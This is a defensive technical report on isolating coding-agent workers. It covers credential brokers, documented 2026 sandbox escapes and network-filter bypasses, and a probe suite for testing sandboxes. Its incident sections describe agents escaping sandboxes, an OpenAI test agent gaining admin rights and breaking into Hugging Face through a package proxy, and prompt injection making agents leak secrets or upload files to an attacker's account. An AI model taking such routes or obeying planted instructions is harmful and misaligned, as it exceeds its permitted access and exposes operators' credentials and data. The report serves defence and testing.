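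Other web traffic goes through Squid, a proxy that enforces a list of permitted domains. According to GitHub, firewall rules redirect the agent's web connections to Squid even if a program ignores the proxy settings. The setup process drops its permission to change those rules before it launches the agent, so the agent cannot remove them. Workflow authors can allow individual domains or bundles of them, such as the servers that host Python packages.

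GitHub also uses the API proxy to track token use. The harnesses logged this in different formats, and some historical data was incomplete. The proxy writes one record per API call in a common format, with the model, the provider, the time, and the input, output and cached tokens. GitHub stores these records with the firewall's audit logs, not with the agent's output files. A supervisor can also trust them more than the harness's own logs, which a hijacked harness could falsify.

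GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) announced a 24-hour limit for each workflow in this system, counted in "effective tokens", a measure meant to make different kinds of token comparable. A week later, *Effective Tokens replaced by AI Credits* (2026) announced a switch to credits tied to prices. The change is sensible because operators want to limit spending, and the same number of tokens can cost very different amounts. But workflow authors have to update old budget fields by hand, and a supervisor that depends on such a limit should test it after an update.

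GitHub warns that the proxy should not count as "a separate caller-authentication boundary" for code already running inside the agent's container. Any process there can send a request to the proxy, and the proxy will add the credential.

This limitation is less serious for GitHub than it would be for a supervisor with many workers. Each job has its own virtual machine and proxy, so all of the proxy's callers belong to one agent. If twenty workers shared a proxy, it would need worker tokens or separate sockets to tell them apart. Even these would identify only the worker, not the process making the request, because every process in the sandbox can read the same token.

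### Docker Sandboxes' credential proxy

In Docker Sandboxes, where each agent has its own microVM, the broker is a proxy on the host that intercepts the sandbox's web requests. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the proxy determines whether each request's destination belongs to a known service, which header to write and which value to put in it. It then overwrites the login header and forwards the request. The agent has only a placeholder inside the sandbox, such as `proxy-managed`. Users can set a longer placeholder for agents that check a key's format at startup.

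Each service has a fixed list of domains. Anthropic's includes `api.anthropic.com`, `claude.ai` and two others, and OpenAI's includes `chatgpt.com`. The extra domains probably help harnesses that use an account login, but they also lead the proxy to add the credential to requests that don't go to the model endpoint. Matching by domain does not limit which functions the worker calls, which models it uses or how much it spends, so an operator has to set those limits at the vendor or put another broker in the path.

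Docker stores the credentials in the operating system's keychain, or it can store a reference to a password manager instead. On a Linux server without a keychain, where a supervisor would often run, Docker falls back to a file protected only by file permissions, so any process under the same account can read it. The agent's microVM prevents the agent from reading the file unless the user mounts its folder, but it doesn't restrict other programs on the server.

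Docker can also run a command on the host to fetch a credential, and it caches the result for 55 minutes by default. The command runs in a fresh temporary folder. Docker advises users to keep the helper program and its settings outside any folder that a sandbox can write to, because otherwise the worker could alter a program that later runs on the host with the user's permissions. The same risk applies to any broker that calls an outside program for its secrets.

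Credentials apply to all sandboxes by default, but a user can limit a credential to a single sandbox. A supervisor could use this to give each worker a separate vendor key with its own spending limit. However, if the operator removes a sandbox's own credential, the proxy immediately switches to the shared one, if it exists. A worker that the operator meant to cut off could then continue on the shared key. The supervisor can avoid this by never storing a shared credential.

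For account logins, the user signs in on the host and the proxy refreshes the token. The real token normally stays outside the sandbox, but a kit, Docker's term for a package that defines an agent and its needs, can turn off this protection and send the token in. An earlier edition of Docker's *Manage credentials* warned that the protection did not work for third-party agents, so a login inside the sandbox stored the real token there. Whichever edition applies, an operator should search a new sandbox for a real token after the first login.

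In the earlier edition, the proxy replaced custom placeholders anywhere in a request, but it now replaces them only in headers. This is safer because services often store or display the body of a request, and a secret placed there could come back to the worker in a later response.

Third-party kits also need the user's approval for each credential and domain. When nobody is present to approve, the sandbox starts without the credential and at most prints a warning. This is a good default for security, but a supervisor has to write the approvals in advance or its workers will start and then fail at their first model request.

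### Aegis OS's per-sandbox token

Aegis OS gives each sandbox its own proxy listener and ties the agent's identity to that connection. The proxy does not take the identity from headers, so a worker cannot claim to be another agent by changing one. On macOS, the Seatbelt profile permits connections only to the local port of the sandbox's own listener.

Linux requires an extra step because the sandbox has a separate network namespace and cannot reach the host's ports. A small program inside the sandbox forwards requests to a Unix socket, much like the relay described earlier. Other agents' sockets stay visible inside the sandbox, so an agent could connect to one and use another agent's credentials. To prevent this, Zhao requires each connection to present a random token that belongs to one sandbox. Mounting only the agent's own socket would also work, and using both protects against a mistake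 in either.

The agent holds a placeholder such as `$AOS_SECRET_GH`, and the proxy replaces it with the real secret only if the request matches the secret's scope. A scope names a domain, the permitted HTTP methods (such as GET and POST) and a path prefix. The proxy normalizes the path before matching it, so a different spelling of the same path doesn't bypass the scope. It also scans the URL and the first 64 KiB of the body for text that looks like a key.

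Zhao tested this part with ten requests. Four went to permitted domains for which the secret was not valid, four used a forbidden method or path on the right domain, and two contained a secret in the address or body. The proxy refused all ten, and all ten succeeded when Zhao switched the component off. This is better evidence than documentation alone, but Zhao wrote both the proxy and the tests, and acknowledges designing each group of attacks around one component. Zhao also concedes that the scanner looks only for known formats, so encoded secrets and ordinary source code pass through.

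In Zhao's examples, the protected credential is a GitHub token, while the harness keeps its own model login outside the sandbox. The proxy still needs an added certificate for encrypted traffic, and Zhao suggests a temporary certificate authority for each session. The scoping rules would work well in a model broker, where one rule could allow POST requests to the model endpoint and nothing else.

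### NVIDIA OpenShell

NVIDIA's OpenShell, a system for running agents in sandboxes, comes closest to the broker described here. Every sandbox has an address for model requests, `inference.local`. According to NVIDIA's *About Inference Routing*, a component called the privacy router removes the credentials that the worker sent, forwards only approved headers and adds the real credentials. The router also replaces the model name with the one the operator configured, according to NVIDIA's *Inference Routing*. Programs that require a key can send any placeholder.

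If the broker replaces the model name in each request, it doesn't need a separate model check, because the worker can't choose the model. This also prevents some harnesses from using a cheaper model for minor tasks. An older edition of NVIDIA's *About Inference Routing* describes one provider and one model for each gateway, shared by every sandbox on it. Under that arrangement, a supervisor with Claude Code and Codex workers would need two gateways.

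Code in the sandbox can also try to contact a vendor directly rather than through the special address. OpenShell applies its general network rules to those connections, so the operator has to make sure that the rules block the vendors' servers. Otherwise, a worker with its own key could bypass the router.

### API keys, cloud identities and subscriptions

A broker can technically hold any credential that fits in a request, but the vendor's terms determine which ones are allowed. API keys have the clearest support, because Anthropic recommends a proxy that adds them to an agent's requests.

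Federated identities also suit a broker because vendors built them for programs on a customer's own systems. GitHub added Anthropic's version to its Claude workflows in June 2026, so repositories no longer need to store a long-lived key. Another option is a cloud account that offers the same models, although its credentials may carry permissions unrelated to models.

It is less clear whether a broker may use consumer subscriptions. Docker's proxy can hold account logins for Claude Code and Codex, while Varlock tells its users to connect Claude with an API key rather than a subscription token. Neither establishes what Anthropic or OpenAI permits. A subscription is priced for one person, and a vendor may object to twenty unattended workers sharing it, even if the broker handles the login perfectly. The vendor could suspend the account, which would stop every worker at once. The question mostly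 no longer applies to Gemini CLI, because its consumer service has ended.

An operator should use API keys or federated identities for a fleet. Before putting a personal subscription in a broker, an operator should read the vendor's current terms for that type of account and, if those terms don't mention automated use, ask the vendor.

### Repositories and package registries

The same pattern works for code repositories and private package registries, but the credentials there are more powerful. A stolen or misused model key mostly costs money and exposes prompts, while a repository token may be able to delete branches or publish a package that thousands of people install. The broker therefore needs narrower rules than matching by domain. A token for one repository should not work for another on the same site, and a worker that only installs packages should have a token that cannot publish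 them.

Anthropic describes an alternative that avoids TLS termination. The agent calls a custom tool, such as a git tool that offers a few commands, and a service outside the sandbox makes the authenticated request. The operator can then permit "fetch this repository" without recognising every web request that git might send. A custom tool takes more work to build, and scripts that call git directly will not use it.

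Docker uses the same proxy for registries, and it can restrict a registry credential to one sandbox or keep it on the host. If a kit needs a credential only to install its software, the proxy stops adding it before the agent starts. A supervisor can similarly download private packages before the worker starts, so that the broker never has to hold a registry token for the worker.

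## What vulnerability and incident reports show

A vulnerability report describes a flaw in particular versions of a program. The finder usually tells the vendor first and publishes the details later, often after a fix. Many flaws have a public identifier, called a CVE number, and a severity score from 0 to 10. An incident report describes a failure in operation. Most of the 2026 reports on coding agents describe researchers' demonstrations, and few concern the kernel or the hypervisor. The failures were mainly in the parts around the sandbox, such as the credential proxy, the shared folders and the host programs that handle an agent's files.

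### Brokers that released a credential

A flaw in Docker Sandboxes, published on 30 November 2026, defeated the main purpose of a broker. Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, found that later versions of a third-party kit were not limited to the credentials and domains the user had approved. According to Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, after a user approved a kit once, an update could have the developer's real Anthropic, OpenAI or GitHub key sent to an attacker. The agent did not have to break out of its microVM, because the fault was in how the host handled credentials.

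PCQuest reports that the flaw affected Docker Sandboxes from version 0.43.0 until the fix in 0.55.0, and that 13 services shared the faulty code. Kennedy demonstrated the flaw with a test Anthropic credential, and the disclosure does not confirm widespread exploitation. Endor Labs sells tools for governing coding agents, so it gains from publicity about such flaws, but Docker's fix is good evidence that this one was real. Since version 0.55.0, Docker Sandboxes has restricted both API keys and account-login tokens to their approved destinations.

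A broker with fixed destinations is much less exposed to this failure, because a package update cannot change its destinations. A supervisor that uses Docker's kits should pin each one to a reviewed version and treat any update as a new request for approval.

Two other faults in the same proxy became public on 8 October 2026, according to stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes*, which collects descriptions of 12 flaws found in the product that year. In CVE-2026-105452, the proxy removed extra login headers only if it recognised their values as placeholders. It could therefore forward an unfamiliar credential from the sandbox alongside the real one, and some services might then have accepted the request and any data in it under an attacker's account.

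CVE-2026-105570 could expose real access and refresh tokens to the sandbox when a user completed an account login. Docker's proxy normally masks the tokens that a service returns after login, but the masking code treated host names as case-sensitive, while the routing code did not.

In both cases, the proxy filtered for specific items and missed a variant. Building each outgoing request from approved headers would have prevented the earlier flaw, and a broker that refreshes logins itself does not need to pass token replies to a worker. The two flaws have medium severity scores, 5.9 and 6.7, although one could put real login tokens inside the sandbox, which the proxy is meant to prevent. An operator should rank flaws by their effect on the design in use as well as by their published scores.

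### Host programs that trusted the agent's files

Pillar Security, which sells monitoring software for coding agents, published a series of findings in July 2026. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven ways to escape the sandboxes of Codex, Gemini CLI, Antigravity and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. In most of them, the agent only wrote a file that it had permission to write, and a program outside the sandbox later ran that file or followed instructions in it.

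| Product | What failed | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | The Seatbelt profile allowed everything it did not forbid, and so left risky system features within reach | Google accepted the report as valid but lowered its rating |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Docker's local socket gave a restricted agent a second place to run commands | Fixed, with one advisory listed for the three products |
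| Cursor | The editor's Python extension ran an interpreter from the project folder | Fixed |
| Cursor | Rules protected git's usual folder name, but git accepts other names | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Codex CLI | A list of safe commands covered their names but not their arguments | Fixed in 0.95.0; OpenAI paid a bounty for a high-severity flaw |
| Cursor | The editor ran hooks from a settings file in the project | Fixed in 3.0.0 as CVE-2026-48124 |
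| Antigravity | The editor ran a task file that the agent had written | Google accepted the report as valid but lowered its rating |

Google lowered its ratings because it considered the flaws difficult to exploit. For the Seatbelt flaw, it said an attacker would need social engineering, or a user who trusts a repository containing hidden instructions. That reasoning is fair for a developer who works on familiar projects, but it does not apply to a supervisor whose workers open strangers' repositories all night.

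The Seatbelt finding also points to a risk in profiles that allow by default, such as the macOS profile of Aegis OS. Cohen and colleagues say such a profile blocks only what somebody remembered to list. They recommend denying by default, treating project settings that can start programs as sensitive, and keeping agents away from privileged local services unless a task needs them.

A supervisor on a server avoids several of these flaws because no editor is running there. The risk returns when a developer opens the worker's folder in Cursor or VS Code to review the result. Reviewing the filtered patch in a clean clone avoids that risk.

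Other vendors repaired similar flaws in 2026. Claude Code before version 2.1.2 failed to protect its settings file from code in the sandbox, a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10 (vuln.today, *CVE-2026-25725*, 2026). In Cursor before version 2.5, prompt injection could lead to code execution through CVE-2026-26268 (The Hacker News, 2026). Cursor called this flaw a sandbox escape in a February alert. In Docker Sandboxes from 0.31.0 until 0.50.0, git on the host could apply settings that a worker had written into a shared repository (CVE-2026-121614, November 2026). The flaw affected directly mounted repositories but not clone mode, which mounts the repository read-only.

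Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three reports, received between mid-2025 and January 2026, in which Claude Code acted on a project's files before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In the simplest case, a hook in the project's settings ran at start-up, before the trust prompt. Anthropic fixed each problem by making Claude Code ignore the project's settings until the user accepts the prompt.

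When nobody is there to accept or refuse project settings, a supervisor must be especially careful with any that set the model's address, because the harness sends its credential to that address. If the worker holds only a worker token and has no route to outside addresses, a redirected request does little harm and would probably just fail.

The supervisor's own tools for collecting results can have the same weakness. Docker's copy command could reach outside the shared workspace, so a user copying a file could unknowingly expose or overwrite other files on the host (CVE-2026-103916, November 2026, severity 8.4). A Docker library for unpacking archives could write outside its destination folder (CVE-2026-17106, August 2026). An operator can limit the damage from such flaws by collecting results under an account that can write only to one empty folder and cannot read anything valuable.

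### Host files shared into a virtual machine

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, can run commands in a Linux virtual machine on a Mac. Researchers at Accomplish AI found a way out of this machine, which they named SharedRoot. The user chooses which folders to connect, but according to The Hacker News, Cowork shared the Mac's entire disk with the virtual machine and allowed writing to it. Only the administrator account inside the virtual machine could access the shared disk, but a flaw in the machine's Linux kernel, CVE-2026-46331, let an ordinary process gain administrator rights. The agent could then read and change any file that the Mac's user could, including SSH keys and cloud credentials.

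Anthropic had written that the selected workspace and the `.claude` folder were mounted and that "nothing else on the host is visible". That was true for the agent's ordinary account but not for the guest's administrator account. The hypervisor apparently worked as intended, but the shared disk left the guest's kernel as the only real barrier. In this respect, the virtual machine was no better than a shared-kernel sandbox.

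Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no fix. The latest version of Cowork runs sessions in the cloud by default, which avoids the problem, but people who run it locally remain exposed. Accomplish estimated that the flaw affected about 500,000 macOS users. In one place, The Hacker News calls the flaw patched, which seems to refer to the new default.

Accomplish recommends sharing only the connected folders, or at least making the larger mount read-only. It also suggests disabling user namespaces for ordinary accounts, tightening the seccomp filter and stopping the kernel from loading extra modules automatically. Limiting the mount is the most valuable change because it protects against undiscovered kernel flaws. Oren Yomtov of Accomplish argues that similar flaws appear so regularly that users who patch them one at a time will always be behind.

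Anthropic also rejected a report from the security company Armadin about Cowork on Windows. Armadin described one flaw that let an attacker run commands as the sandbox's administrator and another that removed the sandbox's network restrictions. It had confirmed both on Claude Desktop version 1.9255.2.0. Armadin reported the flaws on 20 March, Anthropic replied four days later, and Armadin published on 1 July (SiliconANGLE, *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk*, 2026). Anthropic replied that an attacker would already need to be running code on the host.

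The objection is reasonable for a personal computer, since somebody who controls the user's account has little need to enter the virtual machine. It is weaker on a server where several programs of uncertain quality share one account. The same applies to a flaw in Claude Desktop for macOS, described in Rapid7's *CVE-2026-7574*. Versions from 1.1348.0 to 1.2278.0 started Cowork's virtual machine without checking whether anyone had altered its disk image. A program already running as the user could change the image and keep control of the virtual machine through later restarts. Rapid7 advises users to upgrade past 1.2278.0. A supervisor should keep its disk images where no worker can write, and check each image against a known fingerprint before booting from it.

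Docker Sandboxes also had several flaws in the code that connects the virtual machine to the host. *CVE-2026-18171* (2026), in the database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes one that affected host folders an operator had attached as read-only to a running sandbox. Docker applied the restriction inside the virtual machine but not in the host's file-sharing service, so code in the sandbox could still write to them.

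Two flaws published on 15 September 2026 were worse. On macOS, the file-sharing service could go outside the shared workspace and read or modify any host file available to its account (CVE-2026-77179). Its severity score of 9.4 is the highest of the 12 in stack.watch's list. The relay that connects the sandbox to Unix sockets on the host could connect to sockets outside the workspace (CVE-2026-79994). In each case, the host program looked up a path a second time without checking that it still led to the same place. The general fix is to open the file or socket once, check what was opened, and keep using it. Anthropic's advice for Cowork's shared folders is similar, and says that the program has to follow any links before it checks a path.

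### Network filters that missed a route

On 12 October 2026, the security startup AIR disclosed a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a service for running code in isolated environments. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that an agent could pass information to an unapproved server by using the way an approved server handles digital certificates. The sandbox never contacted the unapproved server itself, so the filter had only a permitted connection to check.

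AIR's technical chief, Niv Hoffman, said Vercel had asked for time because it did not yet know how to fix the flaw. Vercel did not immediately answer Smalley's request for comment. AIR had found no sign of exploitation but could not rule it out, and Hoffman thought the flaw had existed for a long time. AIR has a commercial interest in alarming findings about sandboxes, but Vercel did not dispute the flaw in its reported reply.

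Vercel had already warned in its documentation about the limit that makes domain fronting possible. AIR's finding goes further because the approved server was genuine but still passed the data on. In August, Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* had argued that untrusted code needs only one overlooked network path. Its examples include a DNS resolver left available in an otherwise disconnected environment and an empty allowlist that fails open.

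A worker that can reach the network only through a model-egress broker would probably not be exposed to AIR's flaw, because the broker makes its own encrypted connection to the vendor and does not need to pass on a certificate from the worker. Vercel's default policy allows access to the whole public internet, so an operator there has to choose a stricter policy.

OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), published on 18 June, reports that the allowlist in Docker Sandboxes covered web traffic but not DNS lookups. The built-in DNS server forwarded any name to the host's resolver, so code in the sandbox could send data out in the names it looked up. VulDB's *Docker Sandboxes up to 0.32.x DNS Resolution communication channel to intended endpoints* credits the finding to Sophie Lemos. Docker's current documentation, in which lookups follow the network policy, presumably describes the repaired version.

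Docker disclosed a second network flaw on the same day. The sandbox blocked ICMP traffic when it created a network, but did not reapply the block when Docker's background service restarted and rebuilt that network. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026) lists the affected versions as 0.14.0 until 0.33.0. A similar but milder flaw lasted until version 0.53.0. After an operator closed a port that a sandbox had opened on the host, a restart could reopen it (CVE-2026-126330). A supervisor that checks its network rules only when it creates a worker would miss both flaws, so it has to repeat the check after a restart.

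### Permitted services that led further

In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests with some safeguards switched off, agents at OpenAI reached the internet through a package proxy and then broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI ran the proxy, JFrog's Artifactory, to give the agents controlled access to software. One agent had already gained administrator rights on the virtual machine around its sandbox, but OpenAI reports that network controls blocked it until it exploited the proxy. Willison (2026) links to the notes for Artifactory release 7.161.15, which list eight CVEs credited to OpenAI.

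An agent that is allowed to reach a service may also be able to use that service's own network connections. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) recommends limiting a package proxy's outgoing connections to the registries it serves and blocking functions that package downloads never require, such as administration and token renewal. It also advises operators to watch the proxy for unusual traffic and to secure any service an untrusted worker can reach as if it were exposed to the internet. GitLab sells a software development platform, but the advice does not depend on its products.

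All of this applies to the broker too, since it accepts input from untrusted workers and connects to the internet. If an attacker took over a broker that could connect only to three vendors' addresses, the credentials in it would still be at risk, but the attacker would have far fewer places to send them.

An attacker can also steal data through a permitted service whose software has no flaw. Willison (2026), in a note of 14 January, credits the company PromptArmor with showing that Claude Cowork could send a user's files to Anthropic's own API under an attacker's key. The API's address was on Cowork's allowlist because the product cannot work without it. Anthropic confirms that hidden instructions in a workspace file could lead Claude to upload other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. It describes an allowlist entry as a grant of every function available at that address.

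Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that forwards requests to Anthropic's API only if they carry the session token issued to that virtual machine. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch outside content. This closes the gap later reported in Docker's proxy as CVE-2026-105452.

Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. This location is a weakness because a process that gains administrator rights in the guest, as in SharedRoot, could presumably alter or bypass the proxy. A supervisor can do better by keeping the check in the broker, which runs outside the worker and already identifies each worker by its separate socket.

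### Permitted outputs that carried secrets

Many projects run coding agents in GitHub Actions, where an agent may read a new issue or pull request and post a reply, which is often public. If the job also has access to secrets, a stranger can use the issue or pull request to trick the agent into publishing them in the reply it is meant to post.

In 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security tested this on the vendors' own repositories for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reports that he used the vendors' default configurations and that Anthropic's pipeline leaked secrets. Meged builds automated penetration-testing agents at Novee, so the findings also advertise the company's work. His explanation is still persuasive. Two parts of the harness each made a decision that wasn't wrong by itself: one approved a command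 because it only read data, and the other published the output because that was its normal job.

Anthropic patched each finding and paid a bounty for it, but Meged then found another way through. In the last round, he recovered secrets without any connection to an attacker's server. One of the flaws was assigned CVE-2026-54316, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*. Meged argues that each patch moved the boundary without changing the design, though he does not accuse Anthropic of careless repairs. He wants the harness to check again when it uses or publishes something, instead of relying on an earlier approval.

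In Google's more ordinary case, Gemini CLI did not enforce a restriction the operator had configured. The resulting advisory has a severity score of 10. In version 0.39.1, Gemini CLI began applying the operator's list of permitted tools even in the mode that skips approval. The Hacker News quotes Google's warning that some existing workflows may fail silently after the change. Google also changed how the program decides what to trust when nobody is present.

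The Codex finding concerned jobs whose stages shared a workspace, where a later stage trusted files that an earlier one had left. OpenAI's sandbox protected a list of known paths, but the list did not include everything the later stage would read. A supervisor can largely avoid this problem by starting each stage in a new workspace and passing on only a reviewed patch. eSecurity Planet reports that all three vendors released mitigations.

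Other researchers independently found the same kind of leak. Microsoft (2026) reported in June that Claude Code's GitHub Action could expose a workflow's secrets when it processed untrusted content. In April, researchers had published similar attacks under the name "Comment and Control". VPNCentral's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot* lists an Anthropic API key and a GitHub token among the secrets those attacks exposed through pull request comments. VPNCentral is a minor outlet, but its account fits Microsoft's.

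These leaks are the best practical evidence for keeping the vendor credential outside the worker. A network allowlist would not have stopped a GitHub comment, because commenting was part of the agent's task, but an API key that was never in the job could not have appeared in the comment. The operator still needs something like GitHub's separate review stage to protect any other secrets in the job.

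### Which failures involved a kernel

| Case | Kernel or virtual-machine isolation |
|---|---|
| Docker's credential proxy (three flaws) | Not involved |
| Pillar's seven findings | No kernel flaw; host programs, local services or loose rules did the work |
| SharedRoot | A flaw in the guest's kernel, followed by access to a disk that Cowork had shared |
| Docker's file-sharing service and socket relay | Crossed the virtual machine's boundary through host programs, without a kernel flaw |
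| Vercel's certificate flaw; Docker's DNS and ICMP flaws | Not involved |
| OpenAI's package proxy | An agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, but needed the proxy to reach the internet |
| Cowork's file uploads; secrets in GitHub comments | Not involved |

On this evidence, moving from containers to microVMs would have prevented few of the failures, which is a reason to check the configuration first when time is short.

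The table probably understates how often a kernel flaw could have let a worker out, so it does not show that kernels are the safe part. Kernel flaws usually appear in reports about Linux rather than coding agents, and researchers who study a harness tend to look at what is new in it. CVE-2026-46331 was a general Linux flaw that would hardly feature in a discussion of coding agents if Accomplish had not used it against Cowork.

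Anthropic draws a related conclusion from its own products. It writes that the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor have been dependable, while the allowlist proxy it built itself failed. This account is more credible because it reflects poorly on Anthropic. It is also relevant to the broker, which in most deployments will be new code with far fewer users than Linux or gVisor.

### How common such failures are

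A case report proves that a failure was possible in one version and one configuration. It does not show how many installations had the flaw or how many attackers tried to exploit it. Most of the cases above are demonstrations, and researchers who test a sandbox and find no flaw probably don't publish.

CVE counts can miss many reported flaws. *BadVibes* (2026), a presentation at the security conference Black Hat Asia, lists 26 command-injection flaws that its researchers reported in 16 coding tools. Only seven had CVE numbers, and five of those were reserved and not yet public, so a search of the public records at that time would have found two of the 26.

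The CVE count also depends on how openly a vendor reports its own flaws. Docker itself issued the CVE record for the ICMP flaw, and its long list for 2026 may partly reflect that practice. A harness with no CVEs may be well built, or nobody may have looked for flaws in it. Commercial interests also affect the record, because security companies benefit when their findings are rated severe and vendors benefit when those findings are rated minor.

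Few incident counts come with a known total number of attempts. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* discusses Anthropic's review of 141,006 evaluation runs, which found three incidents involving real targets, or about one per 47,000 runs. In a separate exercise in February 2026, Anthropic's testers tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt that asked for cloud credentials. Claude sent the credentials out in 24 of 25 attempts.

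The review's rate covers evaluation runs in general, while the testers' rate comes from a prompt they wrote to succeed. Neither is an estimate for an ordinary night of coding work. For a supervisor that accepts tasks or code from strangers, the rate of 24 out of 25 is more relevant, since an attacker also chooses the prompt.

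## Escape tests for files, processes, IPC, DNS and network

A simple test of the running sandbox would have caught many of the flaws described in these reports. For example, one lookup from inside a Docker sandbox would have revealed that its DNS server forwarded queries for any name. A probe is a scripted check, run inside the sandbox, that a forbidden action fails or a permitted one succeeds. The supervisor runs a fixed set of probes, called an acceptance suite, in each new sandbox and starts the harness only if they all pass.

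### Direct, adversarial and enablement probes

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, use three kinds of probe in Boundary-Bench, a tool that measures how coding agents perform under security restrictions:

- A direct probe attempts a forbidden action, such as writing to a system folder, and confirms that it fails.
- An adversarial probe attempts the same action by a simple detour, such as a nested shell, a numeric address, a different port or a child process.
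- An enablement probe confirms that permitted work still succeeds.

A direct probe means little without an enablement probe. A firewall script from Anthropic's repository, copied in CodeFactor's *init firewall*, tries to load `https://example.com` and stops with an error if the page loads. Any failure to load counts as a pass, even if `curl` is missing, the network is down or the site is offline. OpenAI's Codex repository has the same test in its *init firewall* script. A longer excerpt in Glama's *init firewall* also checks that GitHub's API is reachable, which rules out a missing `curl` and a dead network. It does not rule out an outage at `example.com`, so a supervisor should test against a server that its operator runs.

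*SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) contains 51 checks for platforms that run code from language models. The checks cover system details, files, outside connections and dangerous operations such as shutting down the machine. Each returns Accessed, Denied or Unknown. Denied covers permission errors and any other failure to return the expected result, so a broken check can return Denied even if the sandbox blocked nothing. An acceptance suite should record a pass only when there is evidence that the sandbox refused the operation.

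To avoid damage, the researchers replaced many dangerous actions with harmless substitutes. For example, they checked whether the user had permission to change a file but did not change it. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee what the real action would do. Canaries mostly remove the need for substitutes, because a probe can actually read, change or delete something worthless.

Dyff, a platform for assessing AI systems, already used gVisor and blocked nearly all network traffic, but the checks still found environment variables that contained keys, IP addresses and hashes. This led the team to review whether the container needed those variables. On a research laptop, every attempted outside connection succeeded, which shows that the network checks can detect an open network.

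A more thorough control is to remove the restriction itself, as Zhao did with each component of Aegis OS. An operator should do this once for each probe, in a disposable sandbox. If the probe still passes, it isn't testing that restriction.

### Why a missing result stops the run

The supervisor needs a list of required probes, all of which must pass before it starts a worker. It should treat a missing, interrupted or inconclusive result as a failure, because otherwise it would start a worker behind an untested boundary. Davidovich and colleagues discard a sandbox that fails a required probe and replace it with a fresh one. They also stop if they cannot set up a restriction.

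Developers often do the opposite in their own tests. In a Codex change called *fix: flaky landlock*, the test code first runs a tiny command under Landlock and skips the Linux sandbox tests if the host cannot enforce the restrictions. That is reasonable for developers testing their code, not the host, but an acceptance suite cannot skip the test because it has to find unsuitable hosts.

Escape test results can depend on the host because some sandboxes adapt to it. For example, *fix: fallback to Landlock-only when user namespaces unavailable* made Codex continue with Landlock alone on hosts that refuse user namespaces. The same version of a harness can therefore have different protection on two machines, so a pass on one does not show that it would pass on the other.

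Replacing a failed sandbox is sensible, but the supervisor should limit the number of attempts and alert somebody. Suppose every sandbox has the same fault, which a probe detects 80 per cent of the time. With one attempt, the supervisor has a 20 per cent chance of accepting a faulty sandbox. If it accepts the first pass in up to three attempts, that chance rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent.

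The US government's catalogue of security controls includes a similar rule, SI-6. According to Cloudaware's *SI-6 Security and Privacy Function Verification*, an organisation must verify that its security functions work and alert designated people to failed tests. It must also shut down the system, restart it or take another predefined action.

### How to run the probes

The probes must start the same way as the harness, under the same account and with the same settings. Anthropic warns that commands a user types at Claude Code's `!` prompt usually run outside the sandbox used for Claude's own commands, so they do not test that sandbox. The suite should also include its own small test programs, because the sandbox's disk image may lack a tool or contain an altered version.

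An error message inside the worker is weak evidence of a denial, since other causes can produce the same message. Davidovich and colleagues keep denials that the enforcement mechanism logged separate from those they inferred from error text. They also exclude truncated records from their counts, because such a record can show that a denial occurred but not that none did. An empty log in an acceptance suite may also be incomplete, so before each run the supervisor should make a permitted test connection and confirm that it appears in the log.

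When the suite finishes, the supervisor removes the probes' files and confirms that they are gone. It should activate the worker token only after the sandbox passes, so that a harness started too early cannot reach a model. The broker probes can use a separate test token.

### The suite

In the table, a listener is a program that accepts connections and logs them. The test server is a machine on the internet that the operator controls. The test vendor is a small program that imitates a model provider's API. The canary key is the worthless credential that the broker uses with the test vendor.

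| Class and kind | Set-up | Assertion | Evidence to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files, direct | Canary files in the user's real home, another worker's home and the broker's settings folder | The worker cannot read any of them by full path | The error for each path; a successful read by the supervisor |
| Files, adversarial | A link in the workspace that points to each canary | Neither the worker nor its child process can read a canary through the link | The errors; a search of all output for the canary values |
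| Files, direct | A disposable folder outside the workspace and a read-only settings file | The worker cannot create, change or delete anything there | The contents before and after, as seen from the host |
| Files, enablement | A small sample project | The worker can read, edit and build it | Exit codes; the edited file |
| Processes, direct | A marker process on the host with a canary in its environment | The worker cannot see, signal or inspect it | The worker's process list; the marker still running |
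| Processes, direct | A program that normally runs with administrator rights | Starting it gives the worker no additional rights | The worker's user and capabilities before and after |
| Processes, adversarial | A child process that detaches from its parent | The child has the same restrictions and stops with the worker | The child's probe results; the host's process list afterwards |
| Processes, enablement | A test program with several child processes | The worker can start and stop its own children | Exit codes |
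| IPC, direct | Listeners or disposable services at the usual Docker and SSH-agent sockets | The worker cannot connect | The listeners' or services' logs |
| IPC, direct | Canary text in the keychain and clipboard; a harmless desktop application | The worker cannot read the text or start the application | The errors; the host's process list |
| IPC, direct | A shared-memory object and an open file, both outside the sandbox | The worker cannot use either | The worker's lists of shared memory and open files |
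| IPC, enablement | Private shared memory and the broker's socket | The worker can use both | Exit codes; the broker's log |
| DNS, direct | A DNS zone whose server the tester controls | A lookup of a unique name never reaches that server | The server's log, including a control lookup from the host |
| DNS, adversarial | The same zone | Lookups through other resolvers, local services or a proxy never reach the server either | The same log |
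| Network, direct | The test server, with IPv4 and IPv6 addresses | No TCP connection or UDP packet from the worker arrives | The test server's log |
| Network, adversarial | The same server, with the worker's proxy settings cleared | Other ports and child processes do not get through | The test server's log |
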